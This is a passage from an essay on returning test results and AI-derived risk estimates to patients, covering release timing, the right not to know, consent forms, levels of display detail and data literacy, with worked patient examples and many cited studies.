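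Nearly the same number of people said yes in both analyses, 3,432 and 3,379. Richwine and colleagues divided by all 6,045 people who had had a test in the past year, while Bather and colleagues divided by 4,982 because they left out anyone whose clinician hadn't offered online access to their records. Both teams weighted the answers to match the national population, which shifts the percentages slightly. Among people who had used a portal that year, Richwine and colleagues' figure was 76%. A hospital should expect about 58% if it is planning for all the patients it tests, and 76% if it is planning for its portal users.

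Richwine and colleagues take these numbers on what patients do as evidence of a strong preference for immediate release. I'd be more cautious, because a patient who opens a result when her phone buzzes hasn't necessarily chosen to get it that way. Only 28% of patients recalled anyone giving them the option of receiving results before a clinician could discuss them, 53% said nobody had, and 19% didn't know. People with a recent cancer diagnosis were no more likely to have had the option. Part of the reason may be that, in the researchers' experience, most portals don't let patients set the timing for particular kinds of test unless the hospital pays for custom work.

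In Richwine and colleagues' analysis, 66% of people who looked first said they understood the result. In Bather and colleagues' analysis, 6.6% said they understood it poorly. Both figures come from the same question and are consistent, because another 27% answered "fairly well". Richwine and colleagues counted those people as not understanding, and the 6.6% excludes them.

All of these figures are patients' ratings of their own understanding, and a single question covered both what the result showed and what it meant for their care. Of people with high digital literacy, 77% said they understood, compared with 53% of those with low digital literacy. Some of that gap may reflect differences in confidence. Digital literacy is skill with devices and online tools, and nobody measured data literacy, the ability to read numbers and graphs about oneself.

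*Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* (Bell, Pipito and colleagues, 2026), a small study at the University of Pennsylvania, compared what patients believed their genetic test result was with the laboratory's report. About nine in ten were right. But of the 17 patients with a variant of uncertain significance, a change in the DNA whose effect nobody yet knows, seven thought their result was negative. These patients seem to have been confident in their misreading, so asking them how well they understood the result wouldn't have caught the mistake.

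### The right not to know

The patients in these surveys knew they were having a test, but software that searches medical records can produce an estimate about someone who has never thought about the disease and may not want the estimate. Some argue that people have a right to refuse information about their own health, called the right not to know. *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know* (Mirshekari and Zargari, 2025) links the debate to the 1983 discovery of a genetic marker for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease. After the discovery, healthy people could find out years in advance about an illness that nobody could treat.

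The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 gives people access to information about their health but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed" (quoted in *The best interests of the child and the return of results*). The convention binds only the countries that have ratified it. Belgium and France passed similar laws in 2002. Mirshekari and Zargari object that these texts require doctors to respect a wish but never call it a right. The distinction matters to lawyers, but a Belgian doctor must still respect a patient's refusal to hear her prognosis unless one of the law's exceptions applies.

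The main argument for a right not to know is autonomy. *The Right to Know* sets out the philosopher Roberto Andorno's view that anyone who discloses unwanted information has taken a decision that belonged to the person it concerns. Patients may refuse life-saving treatment, so it would be odd if they couldn't refuse to see a health metric. Another argument is that news of a coming illness can cause distress, stigma, and trouble with insurers and employers, with little benefit to the patient if the illness can't be treated.

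There are several replies, and some are better than others.

**Other people may need the information.** One person's genetic result can reveal a risk to her brother or her children. A patient who avoids a cheap test may also later need expensive care from a public health service, which other people pay for. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, accepts that such a patient may have an obligation to find out, but argues that her doctors still have a duty to respect her right not to know. In his response to commentaries, he adds that her having an obligation doesn't give others permission to enforce it. The objection is fairly weak for most AI-derived estimates. A 14% chance of kidney disease, calculated from Maria's own blood tests, reveals very little about her sister's risk.

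The strongest reply is that the disease may be treatable. The official commentary on the Oviedo Convention allows for telling a patient about a predisposition, even against her stated wish, if she could then take effective preventive measures. Someone who ticked "don't tell me" while thinking of dementia may not have meant to refuse news of an artery problem that a cheap pill could help.

A patient can weigh the risks of not knowing her result only if she knows what kind of information is on offer. A doctor can explain that a program estimates the chance of dementia, how often it's wrong, and what, if anything, people can do about a high score. The patient then knows enough to refuse her own score without having seen it.

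Some critics go further and argue that people can't govern their own lives without accurate knowledge of themselves. In *The Right Not to Know*, Davies and Savulescu (2020) examine this view and the rival view that autonomy means doing what one wants. They conclude that the rival view can't support an unlimited right not to know, and that a duty of self-government can't justify rejecting the right altogether. Critics also argue that the distress of unwanted news is usually minor and temporary. That may be true on average, but the average is little help to a doctor deciding whether to tell a particular frightened patient.

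The right not to know is strongest for findings that are uncertain and that nobody can act on. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* points out that surveys of whether people want to know usually ask about accurate, actionable information. The finding that 96% wanted their test results immediately therefore doesn't show that they would want a rough estimate about an untreatable disease.

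### Predictions of dementia, Parkinson's disease and death

Alzheimer's disease is a good test of these arguments because prediction is advancing faster than treatment. The PreTAD project, in Germany, Switzerland and Spain, studies what people without dementia think about learning their risk. Its scenarios use biomarkers, measurable signs of disease in the blood, but a patient offered an AI-derived estimate would face the same choice. In the study protocol, *Dementia risk estimation in persons at risk and the predictive turn*, Gerards, Baumeister and colleagues (2025) explain that doctors don't recommend routine biomarker testing for people without symptoms, because the predictions aren't accurate enough and no approved drug changes the course of the disease at that stage. They also warn that people confuse a risk with a diagnosis.

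The protocol cites an estimate that tackling risk factors such as lifestyle could prevent up to 45% of dementia cases. This supports showing patients a score only if seeing it makes them more likely to follow advice about things like exercise or blood pressure, since a doctor can give the same advice without a score.

The project's first results, from 390 participants, show that people disagree widely about what counts as a "high risk." Asked what percentage would be a high risk of Alzheimer's dementia, participants gave answers from just above 0% to 100% (Gerards, Hübner and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Perception and Psychosocial Factors in Attitudes and Views*). About 70% put their own chance of developing it within ten years above 10%, and those who gave higher estimates tended to be more anxious and less resilient. A result of 20% could therefore relieve one patient and distress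 another. To learn how a patient might react, a clinician can ask, before calculating the risk, what number the patient expects and what number would frighten them.

People who want to know their risk often want to plan. In *Exploring the views of key stakeholders on dementia risk prediction*, one patient said "forewarned is forearmed", and another wanted time to arrange money and care before somebody else had to do it. Imagining or suspecting a risk of dementia can also feel heavy, as the title of *It feels like a thousand tons* suggests. For that paper, 28 people drew maps of their bodies to show how it felt.

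In *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease*, Luckhaus, Scott Duncan and colleagues (2026) consulted 14 people with the disease from six European countries about three planned AI models. One would predict how a patient will respond to medication, another how the disease will progress, and the third whether a person at risk will develop it. The panel was least concerned about predicting the response to medication, because patients could use the prediction to adjust their doses. They were most concerned about the risk score, because it would go to people who don't yet feel ill and the disease has no cure.

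The panel wanted results they could act on, though some counted planning for retirement as action. They thought a trained professional should deliver any risk score, never an app alone. One woman remembered seeming calm to her doctor until she heard the diagnosis, and dreaded an app that announced, "Oh, congratulations, you probably will develop Parkinson's." They disagreed about whether they wanted a prognosis. One man found living in uncertainty worse than knowing, but the same woman said of her own future, "Nobody can tell me. Maybe that's a good thing."

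The participants were well-informed volunteers, and the researchers told the focus groups to assume that the models worked perfectly. All the participants already had Parkinson's disease, so they know what it's like to get the diagnosis. But as one of them pointed out, they can't speak for healthy people who might prefer never to know.

The hardest case is a prediction of death. For *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 managers, doctors and nurses connected with two Swedish emergency departments. Their region had developed software to estimate a patient's risk of dying unexpectedly within 30 days of a visit, though none of the interviewees had used it yet. One compared the score to a "death sentence" and imagined staff deciding not to bother with the patient. Another opposed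 putting the score in the record, which Swedish patients can read online. Interviewees also asked whether it was right to score someone who had come in about something minor.

Some of them thought a warning might help by prompting a conversation that let a dying patient go home, instead of spending his last hours in an ambulance or an X-ray room. Nobody interviewed patients, so we don't know how many would want the number.

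I think the staff were right to worry about the score but wrong to keep it from patients. If a patient might lose treatment because of a prediction, she is the person most likely to object, and she can't if it is hidden from her. She can decline to hear the percentage, but her doctor still has to tell her that he is proposing different care and why. Much of the benefit doesn't require a number. A doctor can ask any seriously ill patient where she would want to be if she got worse, and mention the estimate only if she wants to hear it.

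### How to ask

The best time to ask patients whether they want to know a metric is before it is calculated. If a hospital asks only the people with high scores, the question itself largely reveals the result. The US ban on information blocking covers information that already exists, so a hospital can also wait to calculate an estimate until the patient has agreed, which keeps the score from appearing on the patient portal before then.

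Ross and colleagues propose a short conversation when a clinician orders a test. The clinician tells the patient that she may see the result before he does, that she can look at once or wait, and where to find reliable information if she looks. He then describes the best and worst cases and how the clinic would contact her in each, and asks for her questions. A sentence may be enough for a cholesterol test, but for a prediction the clinician should also explain what the software predicts, how often it's wrong and whether anything can be done.

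It isn't clear how much a conversation before testing will help. Steitz and colleagues found no significant link between explaining a test beforehand and worry afterwards. Ross and colleagues answer that the survey only recorded whether anyone had explained the reason for the test, so a passing remark counted as much as a proper talk. That is a fair point, and the survey's margin of error was wide enough that it could have missed a large benefit. But this isn't evidence that the conversation they propose works, and they say it still has to be tested. Some patients do want such a conversation. In *Patient discourses on real-time access to test results via hospital portals*, Dutch patients described the stress of deciding whether to look at their results, and suggested discussing it with a professional before the tests began.

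A single yes-or-no question for all results isn't enough. Bell and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Bruno and colleagues in which 57% of patients found it acceptable to get a strep test result through a portal, but only 17% found it acceptable for cancer testing. Khan and Smith (2025), in *What Are Ethical Merits and Drawbacks*, suggest letting patients avoid distressing results during working hours, or until someone can be with them.

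The options patients are offered affect their answers. In *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*, Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues (2023) let patients at a Dutch hospital choose how long the portal should wait before showing their results. More than three-quarters chose the shortest delay for laboratory results (one day), and nearly all chose the shortest for scans and pathology (seven days), according to *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results*. Because patients couldn't choose less than seven days for a scan, we can't tell how many would have liked to see it the same day.

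Patients should be asked separately about alerts. A patient who has decided to wait before seeing a result will find it harder if her phone keeps notifying her that it has arrived. Ross and colleagues want portals to distinguish new results from messages from the care team, so that she can silence alerts for results and wait for the care team's message.

### Changes of mind and defaults

The Penn genetics study is the best test so far of asking patients in advance. Genetic counselors discussed the options before the test and recorded each patient's choice. The hospital had removed "immediate" as the default on the order form, so counselors had to select an option to place the order. Of the 153 patients analyzed, 113 (74%) chose immediate release and 40 (26%) chose to hear from a clinician first.

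After the results came out, the researchers asked the patients how they would like to learn the results of any future genetic test. All 40 who had chosen to hear from a clinician said they would do so again, but only 20 of the 113 who had chosen immediate release (18%) would choose it again.

That startling reversal doesn't mean that 82% regretted looking. Counselors had mostly offered a choice between the portal and a phone call. The later survey added the option of a portal result with a message from the clinician, which 44% of all the patients picked. Many of them probably wanted both the convenience of the portal and an explanation, which nobody had offered together. Counselors had reached 52 of the 113 by phone before those patients saw the result on the portal, so some may have found that they liked the call. Only 11% of the people invited completed the survey, and most respondents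 were white, well-educated women.

Patients who looked at their results first were sometimes upset by them. One saw the word "positive" and panicked, though the result was negative for Lynch syndrome, the inherited cancer risk the patient had feared. Among patients with positive results, 6 of the 12 who saw them first on the portal felt a good deal of anxiety, compared with 3 of the 14 who heard from a clinician, but the groups are too small to rule out chance.

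*Communicating blood test results in primary care* reports that Dutch patients moved the other way, with those who changed their minds about a delay tending to choose a shorter one. The two findings are compatible if people dislike a long silence, whether it comes before or after the result. Either way, a hospital shouldn't treat a patient's choice as binding months later.

A patient who refuses a prediction can ask for it later, but can't go back to not knowing once they've heard it. The default should therefore be not to tell when delay does no medical harm, as with an untreatable disease. When early treatment matters, the default should be to tell, because waiting can cause permanent damage.

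Removing the default works when a clinician is ordering a test with the patient in the room, but not when software runs over 20,000 records, because many people won't reply to a letter asking for their preference. Defaults most affect the people Ross and colleagues worry about, including those with limited English, poor internet access or memory problems, because they are the least likely to find a setting and change it. A hospital should phone some of the people who didn't reply and ask what they would have chosen. If most would have chosen something other than the default, the hospital has set the wrong one.

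### One form, three patients

Suppose a clinic offers people over 60 a yearly check with a blood test and a chest scan. Its software can also estimate each person's chance of a heart attack and of dementia. Before the first appointment, everyone gets this form.

| Kind of result | Choices | If left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine tests | At once; with a clinician's comment | At once |
| Scans and biopsies | At once; with a clinician's comment; by phone first | At once |
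| Estimates of a disease we can prevent or treat | At once; with a clinician's comment; by phone first; not at all | At once |
| Estimates of a disease we can't yet prevent or treat | Talk to me before you calculate it; don't calculate it | Not calculated |

Comments take up to two working days and calls up to three. A patient who has chosen to wait sees a notice when a result is ready and can open it early. Patients can also tick a box to turn off phone alerts. Those who tick "not at all" are asked, "May we still contact you if we find something serious that we can treat?"

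Suppose three patients get the same results. Their cholesterol is high, and their estimated chance of a heart attack within ten years is 14%, enough to discuss a statin. A scan also shows a small lung nodule, which the radiologist thinks is harmless but wants to check again in a year.

Ruth, who is 66, ticked "at once" in the first three rows and asked for a talk about dementia. She reads everything on Tuesday and spends the evening searching the web for lung nodules. A nurse doesn't phone to book the repeat scan until Wednesday. At the dementia talk, the nurse explains that the estimate is rough and wouldn't lead to drug treatment. She asks what Ruth would consider high, and Ruth says 50%. Ruth still wants the number, because she is deciding whether to move closer to her son. The software's estimate is 20%, and the nurse tells her right away. Ruth is relieved. The following year she changes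 her choice for scans to "with a clinician's comment".

Martin, 71, wants his doctor's comments with his blood tests and heart estimate, and a phone call about scans. He nursed his mother through dementia and ticked "don't calculate it" for his own dementia risk. On Tuesday his portal shows only that results are ready and when the clinic will be in touch. On Wednesday he reads his cholesterol result and heart estimate with a note from his doctor about statins, and on Thursday the doctor phones about the nodule on his scan. No dementia score exists, so he can't come across one in his record and a new doctor can't mention it by accident. If a drug becomes available for people without symptoms, the clinic will write to everyone who refused the score, tell them the disease has moved to the row above, and ask again.

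Amina, who is 78 and reads little English, ticked "at once" for blood tests and left the other rows blank. So, by default, the clinic puts her scan and heart estimate on the portal on Tuesday and doesn't calculate a dementia estimate. She never opens the portal. The clinic phones anyone who hasn't opened an abnormal result within two days, so a nurse calls on Thursday with an interpreter, explains the results and goes through the blank rows. Amina wants to hear about scans by phone, with her daughter on the line. The form has no box for that, so the nurse writes it in the margin.

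## Choosing how much detail to show

Once a patient has agreed to see a metric, somebody still has to choose how much detail to show. Ruth heard her estimated dementia risk as a single number, 20%. The nurse could instead have told her only that her risk was lower than she had feared, or printed every measurement the software had used.

### Five levels of detail

A display can show raw data, measured values, a composite score, a category or only advice. For the same night, a watch could show the pulse trace, a heart rate variability of 42 milliseconds, a readiness score of 4, the word "low" or a suggestion to skip today's run.

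Raw data, such as a pulse trace or scan images, are the hardest form of detail for patients to interpret but the easiest to take to another doctor, and they stay useful after the maker changes its algorithm. A patient reading them alone will probably learn little and may mistake the effect of a loose strap for a heart problem. A specialist can check a trace, but a good trace doesn't prove that the number on the screen is right. Software processes the beat intervals in many steps before producing that number, which is why Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025) test the figure a paying customer sees in the app, as they explain in *Contextual equivalence for accurate comparison of wearables requires transparency*.

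Patients can check measured values most easily, by counting their pulse, taking a reading with a cuff or comparing this month with last month. But they can't tell from a number alone what is normal, or whether it is only an estimate, like a watch's figure for deep sleep. *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing* (2026) separates measured data, inferred data and the user's own interpretation. An app could do the same by labelling the deep sleep figure "estimated", or it could leave the figure out. Makers should show only as much detail as their evidence supports.

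A composite score lets people see a change at a glance. *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology* reports that the researchers planning the Mexico City sleep trial chose Samsung's score partly because a scale of 1 to 100 detects changes in one person that categories would miss. The scale does detect more changes, but it also shows more noise. A composite can also stay the same while its parts change, for instance if longer sleep offsets a rising resting pulse. Outsiders can't check how a score is calculated while makers keep their formulas private.

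An overview can include more than a single number. Older people with cancer who tried the app in *Tailored Self-Management App to Support Older Adults With Cancer and Multimorbidity* liked seeing several kinds of data on one page, and one said it helped in making connections between the data.

Patients can read a category without doing arithmetic, and categories suit screens that other people can see. *Envisioning Mobile Data Visualization Libraries for Digital Health* (2026) suggests that a glucose display on a locked phone could show only whether the value is in range or rising, with the exact reading inside the app. The main problem, as with Garmin's readiness score, is at the cut-offs, where nearly identical values can get different labels. Patients can check a category only if the maker shows the value and the threshold beside it.

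Showing only the advice is best when there is one sensible thing to do and little time, such as calling an ambulance. In other situations, a patient who sees only the advice can't tell whether it is firm or marginal, or weigh it against something she cares about more. A clinician can compare the advice with her own judgment, but the patient can only follow it and see what happens. In *When Ubiquitous Health Data Stops Helping* (2026), participants near the end of life often encountered their data as conclusions already drawn for them.

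### What patients with Parkinson's disease want

Parkinson's disease is a good test of these choices because its symptoms change through the day as medication takes effect and wears off. A neurologist may see the patient for 20 minutes every six months.

For *Acceptability of Wearable Digital Devices for Remote Continuous Mobility Monitoring*, Hanrahan, Lumsdon and colleagues (2026) interviewed 72 people with the disease and 20 carers in six countries. Most were open to wearing a device, and many wanted to see the results. "It's not the clinician's data, it's my data," said a 63-year-old woman. But they wanted the data for different purposes, which call for different levels of detail. A 45-year-old woman hoped to prove to dismissive doctors that her medication stops working just before her period, and for that she would need dated values. A 50-year-old man wanted reassurance that he was no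 worse than six months ago, and a category would be enough for that. A 61-year-old woman was scared of watching herself get worse day by day.

Detailed results did not help an 81-year-old woman whose device already reported her walking speed, symmetry and steadiness. She liked the device but said, "I don't know what these results mean." The other interviews are weaker evidence about displays, because 39% of the people with Parkinson's disease had never worn a device and had to imagine one.

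An earlier Irish study, *The Views and Needs of People With Parkinson Disease Regarding Wearable Devices* (Kenny, Moore and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 32 people and held focus groups with 24. Respondents strongly agreed with statements about clinical accuracy 82% of the time, compared with 58% for statements about feedback to the wearer. This gap is weak evidence that feedback is a low priority, because nobody disagreed with any statement and the researchers classed "a sense of ownership of your own health care", with which 75% strongly agreed, under clinical accuracy. In the focus groups, people wanted to know how they compared with others who had the disease, partly to feel less alone. One participant suggested starting with monitoring only and letting people interact with the device at a second stage.

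For *User Experiences of Limb-Worn Wearable Devices for Monitoring Parkinson Disease Motor Function*, Kenny, Sica and colleagues (2025) had six people wear a prototype for 24 hours, then asked them who should get the data. Three wanted the data to go to themselves and their health care team. Two wanted only the team to have them, and one of them explained, "Unless I need to know, I don't want to know." The sixth wanted to keep the data private. The prototype didn't show them any results, so some might have changed their minds after seeing a week of their own results. Still, their answers differed even though they had the same disease, so a clinic can't work out the right display from the diagnosis.

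### Designing the charts with patients

Mobilise-D, a research consortium that validates measures of walking from wearable sensors, asked patients to help design how those measures are displayed. In *Cocreating the Visualization of Digital Mobility Outcomes*, Lumsdon, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of online questionnaires with 48, 79 and 78 people, most of whom had Parkinson's disease or multiple sclerosis.

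In the first round, people described how their condition affected their walking. The researchers matched the answers to things a sensor on the lower back can measure. For Parkinson's disease, these included walking speed, stride length and step count. The researchers then drew 15 charts of a week's walking and asked people to rate each one for usefulness and ease of understanding. A chart passed if at least 75% of a patient group gave it 4 or more out of 5.

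Only two charts, both bar charts comparing indoor with outdoor walking, met the standard for ease among people with Parkinson's disease. No chart met the standard for usefulness. The researchers revised the charts using patients' comments, but none of the eight in the final round met either standard.

The comments help explain this. People could read the bars but couldn't tell whether a stride was short, and one woman in her seventies asked for a normal figure for her age and sex. Others wanted to see when they had taken their medication, how they had felt or whether they had used a walking aid. Some liked pictures that compared the distance walked with running tracks and famous places, but one man found them irritating. One woman suggested letting each user choose the display, which the software couldn't do. Another understood her chart but added, "I'm not sure how I would utilise the information."

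The charts showed a week of someone else's data, so the ratings may underestimate how useful people would find their own. Respondents were also mostly white and well educated. Lumsdon and colleagues advise designers not to default to the basic bar charts of consumer watches. This advice is odd because bar charts were the only displays that passed any test. A simple bar chart with medication times marked would meet several of the requests.

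### Every factor behind a risk score

A risk score also raises the question of which inputs to show. In *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 patients, 8 health professionals and 8 developers about software that predicts depression after childbirth. Patients generally wanted to see every factor behind the score, including those they couldn't change. Some saw this as their right, while others were happy to leave the information and the decisions to their clinician.

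The full list is worth showing because a woman who saw only the factors she could change might conclude that her whole risk was her own doing. She may also notice an old diagnosis or a missing record that her clinician has overlooked. Participants suggested showing which factors raised the estimate and which lowered it, and replacing labels taken straight from the hospital's records system, such as "thyroid preparations", with words patients use.

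The main danger of listing the factors behind a score is that patients will mistake predictors for causes. If being single raises the score, that doesn't mean getting married would lower the risk. The size of each factor's contribution is usually an estimate too. A heading such as "Information in your record that raised this estimate" is safer than "Causes of your risk".

Some factors, such as marital status and body mass index, are sensitive and need careful wording. The consequences of a score can be sensitive too. One patient feared that a high score would lead child protective services to take her child. The software recommended a mental health referral for scores above 30%, but patients didn't understand why the cutoff was 30%. Most patients wanted a clinician to explain the score, but clinicians doubted that they had the time or training to do so.

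### Few people may open the lower layers

Layered disclosure seems to settle many of these disagreements, because a patient who wants one word and a patient who wants every factor can use the same screen. It works only if the people who would benefit from the lower layers open them. The best available counts of how many people open them come from small studies of ordinary health apps, not of AI-derived scores.

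In some studies, users often skipped the more detailed material. In *A Digital Lifestyle App for Hypertension During Pregnancy*, fewer women opened pages deeper in the app. The blood pressure section had 24 sessions, while "Explore more", on subjects such as stress and sleep, had 3, although women had asked for this material in interviews. *Pilot trial of iBDecide* tested a tool that helps young people with ulcerative colitis choose treatments with their doctors. Its 14 users opened the page for comparing medications in only four sessions, out of 130 visits. In *Rams Have Heart, a Mobile App Tracking Activity*, the app had optional slides explaining what to enter, and about half of 52 college students watched them on first reaching them.

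People were much more willing to open layers that showed their own data. In *Capturing Daily Disease Experiences of Adolescents With Chronic Pain*, 49 of 59 teenagers looked at their own symptom history at least once in 55 days. In *Using mHealth for Primary Prevention of Dementia*, 163 of the 167 people who installed the app viewed their personal risk profile. The apps differ too much to support a firm conclusion, and opening a page once in 55 days is weak evidence of interest. But patients are probably more likely to tap "See which afternoons were slower" than "Learn more about walking speed".

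Low use can also result from an app's design. One version of the dementia app had a feature that tailored messages to the user's beliefs, but only 16 of the 50 people with that version used it. The other 34 had chosen topics without the feature or had received too few messages for it to appear.

A layer of detail can be worth keeping even if few people open it. Women in the pregnancy study rarely looked at the food advice, but they valued having it in one place in case they needed it. A page that a thousand patients ignore may be justified if one patient finds a mistake in her record there. But the first screen has to be safe for patients who read nothing else, so it should include anything that would change what they do next, such as a warning that half the data are missing.

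People also express mixed preferences about layered detail. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to redesign Apple's or Google's health app with an AI design tool. Beforehand, participants rated the importance of nine features out of 5. Openness about how metrics are calculated scored highest, at 4.64, while a summary with the option of digging deeper scored 3.57. One participant then built a composite health score, and another removed the sleep score from the screen. All but one were aged 18 to 24, and the researchers did not test whether participants would read an explanation of a calculation if they had one.

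### Tailoring to data literacy

Some people want less interpretation. *Talking to Your Data* (Kovacevic, Husler and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with five members of a research institute's scientific staff. The pilot compared a dashboard of charts with the same dashboard plus an animated character that discussed the data aloud. Each participant played an office worker or a student, using two weeks of real wearable data from somebody else.

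With the character, participants reported less mental effort (a median of 2 out of 7, compared with 5 without it) and made more concrete plans. Yet four of the five said they would rather start with a dashboard when looking at their own data. One highly data-literate participant found it less empowering to have the AI interpret the data than to explore alone. After exploring alone, this participant planned to "reduce the exercise a little bit", while the plan made with the character named specific exercises to do at a desk. The approach that feels more empowering may therefore not lead to the clearest plan. However, the participant was playing a different person each time, so the two plans aren't strictly comparable.

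Kovacevic and colleagues suggest that designers allow for a "data-literacy threshold", above which people prefer to work alone. Their study can't show whether this threshold exists, or where it lies, because it had no participants with low data literacy.

Kovacevic and colleagues asked participants to rate their own statistical literacy in an entry questionnaire. The Subjective Numeracy Scale, a common tool, also asks people how good they are with fractions and percentages. Self-ratings are quick and spare people the embarrassment of a test, but the Penn patients who misread their uncertain genetic results would probably have rated themselves highly.

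Objective tests give patients problems to solve instead. The Newest Vital Sign has six questions about a nutrition label, and the Graph Literacy Scale has 13 about charts. A low score on either may reflect tiredness, poor eyesight or taking the test in a second language. Neither test uses the patient's own data, and someone who has lived with a disease for ten years may read that data better than a stranger's chart. Skill with devices is not a good substitute measure, as the 81-year-old with the walking data shows. An app can test understanding more directly by showing a patient her own week of data and asking, "Was Thursday better or worse than usual for you?" If many people answer wrongly, the chart needs fixing.

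Software can adjust the display without asking the patient. *Personal Care Utility (PCU)* (2025) proposes a scale, modeled on the levels of self-driving cars, that runs from one message for everyone, through messages based on age and sex, to software that responds to a person's routine, situation and emotional state. Automatic tailoring reaches people who never open a settings page. But none of the levels depends on how well the person reads numbers, and tailoring by age could give a 75-year-old retired statistician the same simplified screen as other people that age. Closer tailoring also requires collecting more data about the person.

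The alternative is to ask users how much detail they want. *Returning individual wearable sensor results to participants* (Leonard-Corzo, Bachman and colleagues, 2025) recommends offering people in clinical trials several formats, asking which they prefer and letting them opt out. The researchers work for a company that analyzes wearable data, but their advice is easy for trial teams to follow. Choosing takes effort for participants, though, a problem that *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) calls the "control burden paradox". One participant in that pilot found a detailed, multi-step form too much and wanted something between it and a single step. The form covered who could receive the data, not how to display them, but a long page of display settings would probably get the same reaction.

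A reasonable compromise is for the app to choose a starting level and show a button for more or less detail on every screen. The app should remember the patient's choice but not draw conclusions about the patient from it, since the same person may want a single word on a bad day and the full chart before an appointment.

Using a literacy test to decide how much detail patients see raises a strong fairness objection, even if the test is accurate. Suppose an app shows full figures to people who do well on the test and a colored word to everyone else. People who left school early or are reading in a second language would get the word more often. They couldn't spot an error in figures they never saw, or use the figures to argue for different treatment. They wouldn't ask for the fuller version either, because nothing on the screen would show that it existed. And since people learn to read charts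 partly by using them, the app could preserve the gap in literacy that the test measured.

Patients can receive the same facts in different forms, with the same route to the full record. One person might read a sentence, another a chart, and a third might listen to a recording or talk to a nurse. For example, "You walked more slowly before each tablet" states a finding in plain words without leaving out anything important. AI can now reword a result for each reader, though it may change the meaning.

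An app that leaves out the uncertainty to keep the screen simple gives some patients less information, even if a button opens more detail. Access is also unequal in practice if most well-educated patients open the second layer and hardly anyone else does. A hospital can check for these gaps by asking people who saw each version what the software found, how certain the finding is and what they could do about it. If one group keeps missing a fact, the hospital should move that fact to the first screen or have someone phone those patients.

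### One week of walking at four levels

Joan is 70 and has Parkinson's disease. She wears a sensor on her lower back for a week, and her phone records when she takes her tablets. In an ordinary week she walks 5,000 steps a day at an average of 0.90 meters per second.

| What Joan sees | What she can conclude | What she may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Category and advice:** "Less active than usual. Try a daily walk." | Something has fallen since last month | That her disease is getting worse, or that she has been lazy |
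| **Composite score:** 89, where 100 is her usual level | The fall is about a tenth | That she is walking more slowly, when the fall is in her steps |
| **Measured values:** steps, hours worn, and walking speed between tablets | Her steps fell only on two days when she hardly wore the sensor, and she now slows down more before each tablet | That one week proves her dose is wrong |
| **Raw data:** the sensor's trace, about 180 million numbers for a full week | The sensor lay still for much of Wednesday and Saturday | Almost anything else |

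The score is the average of Joan's steps and speed, each as a percentage of her usual level. She recorded 25,000 steps on the five days she wore the sensor properly, and a total of 2,500 on Wednesday and Saturday. Over seven days that is about 3,930 a day, or 79% of her usual figure. Her average speed was unchanged, at 100%, so the score came to 89. The app labels anything below 90 "less active than usual".

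According to Leonard-Corzo and colleagues, researchers who measure activity typically count a day only if the person wore the sensor for at least 10 hours, and require four such days, including a weekend day. Joan has five, including Sunday. If the app followed this rule, it would drop Wednesday and Saturday, and her score would be 100.

That score would be fairer, but it would still leave out the most useful finding. Last month Joan's walking speed averaged 0.93 meters per second in the first half of the time between tablets and 0.87 in the second half. This week it averaged 1.00 and 0.80. She walked about the same amount in each half, so the overall average is 0.90 both times, and only the separate values for each half show that her speed now drops more between tablets.

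A better first screen would read: "On the five days with enough data, you walked as much as usual. You slowed down more before each tablet than you did last month. This is only one week, but it may be worth telling your neurologist." A bar chart with the tablet times marked would come next, and the trace would be available for anyone who wanted to reanalyze it.

Joan, a retired engineer, goes straight to the chart, while her husband, who drives her to the clinic, has the phone read the three sentences aloud. Both arrive with the same question about her tablets.

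## Showing numbers and risks so that patients read them correctly

Joan could follow her first screen without knowing what a normal walking speed is. Laboratory results and risk estimates are harder to explain in words alone, so patients usually get a number, and how they read it depends heavily on what appears beside it. Most research on this has used ordinary blood tests, but patients have the same problem with a model's estimate and usually even less experience reading one.

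### Why a normal range makes small deviations look urgent

Most patient portals show results in a table with the test's name, the patient's value and a standard range. Patients can see whether their value is outside the range, but not how far outside it has to be before it matters. Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, describe this as a problem of evaluability, because people who have never learned about a test can't tell whether its number is good, bad or dangerous. The team had already found that many people treat every result outside the range as equally urgent.

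Laboratories commonly set a standard range to cover the middle 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person has a 5% chance of falling outside it on any one test. If she has 20 tests with independent results, the chance that at least one will be out of range is 64%.

A table can also cause the opposite mistake, where patients miss an abnormal result. In *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients’ Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results*, a 2014 experiment, people imagined that they had type 2 diabetes, that their last hemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar over several months) was 6.8%, and that their goal was to stay below 7%. A portal table then showed them a new result of either 7.1% or 8.4% beside a standard range of 3.8% to 6.4%, without flagging high values. Only 51% recognized 8.4% as out of range, according to Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues (2026), in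 *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*. People who were better with numbers spotted it more often, so plain tables work worst for patients with low data literacy. The standard range was also a poor fit for these imagined patients, because their earlier result of 6.8% met their goal but fell outside the range.

### The harm-anchor experiment

Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues tested whether it would help to show a harm anchor, which marks the point where clinicians begin to worry. In May 2016 they asked 1,618 American adults from an internet panel to imagine opening a portal and finding three results: a platelet count (platelets help blood clot), alanine aminotransferase or ALT (an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells) and creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove). Each result appeared first slightly outside the standard range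 and then far outside it.

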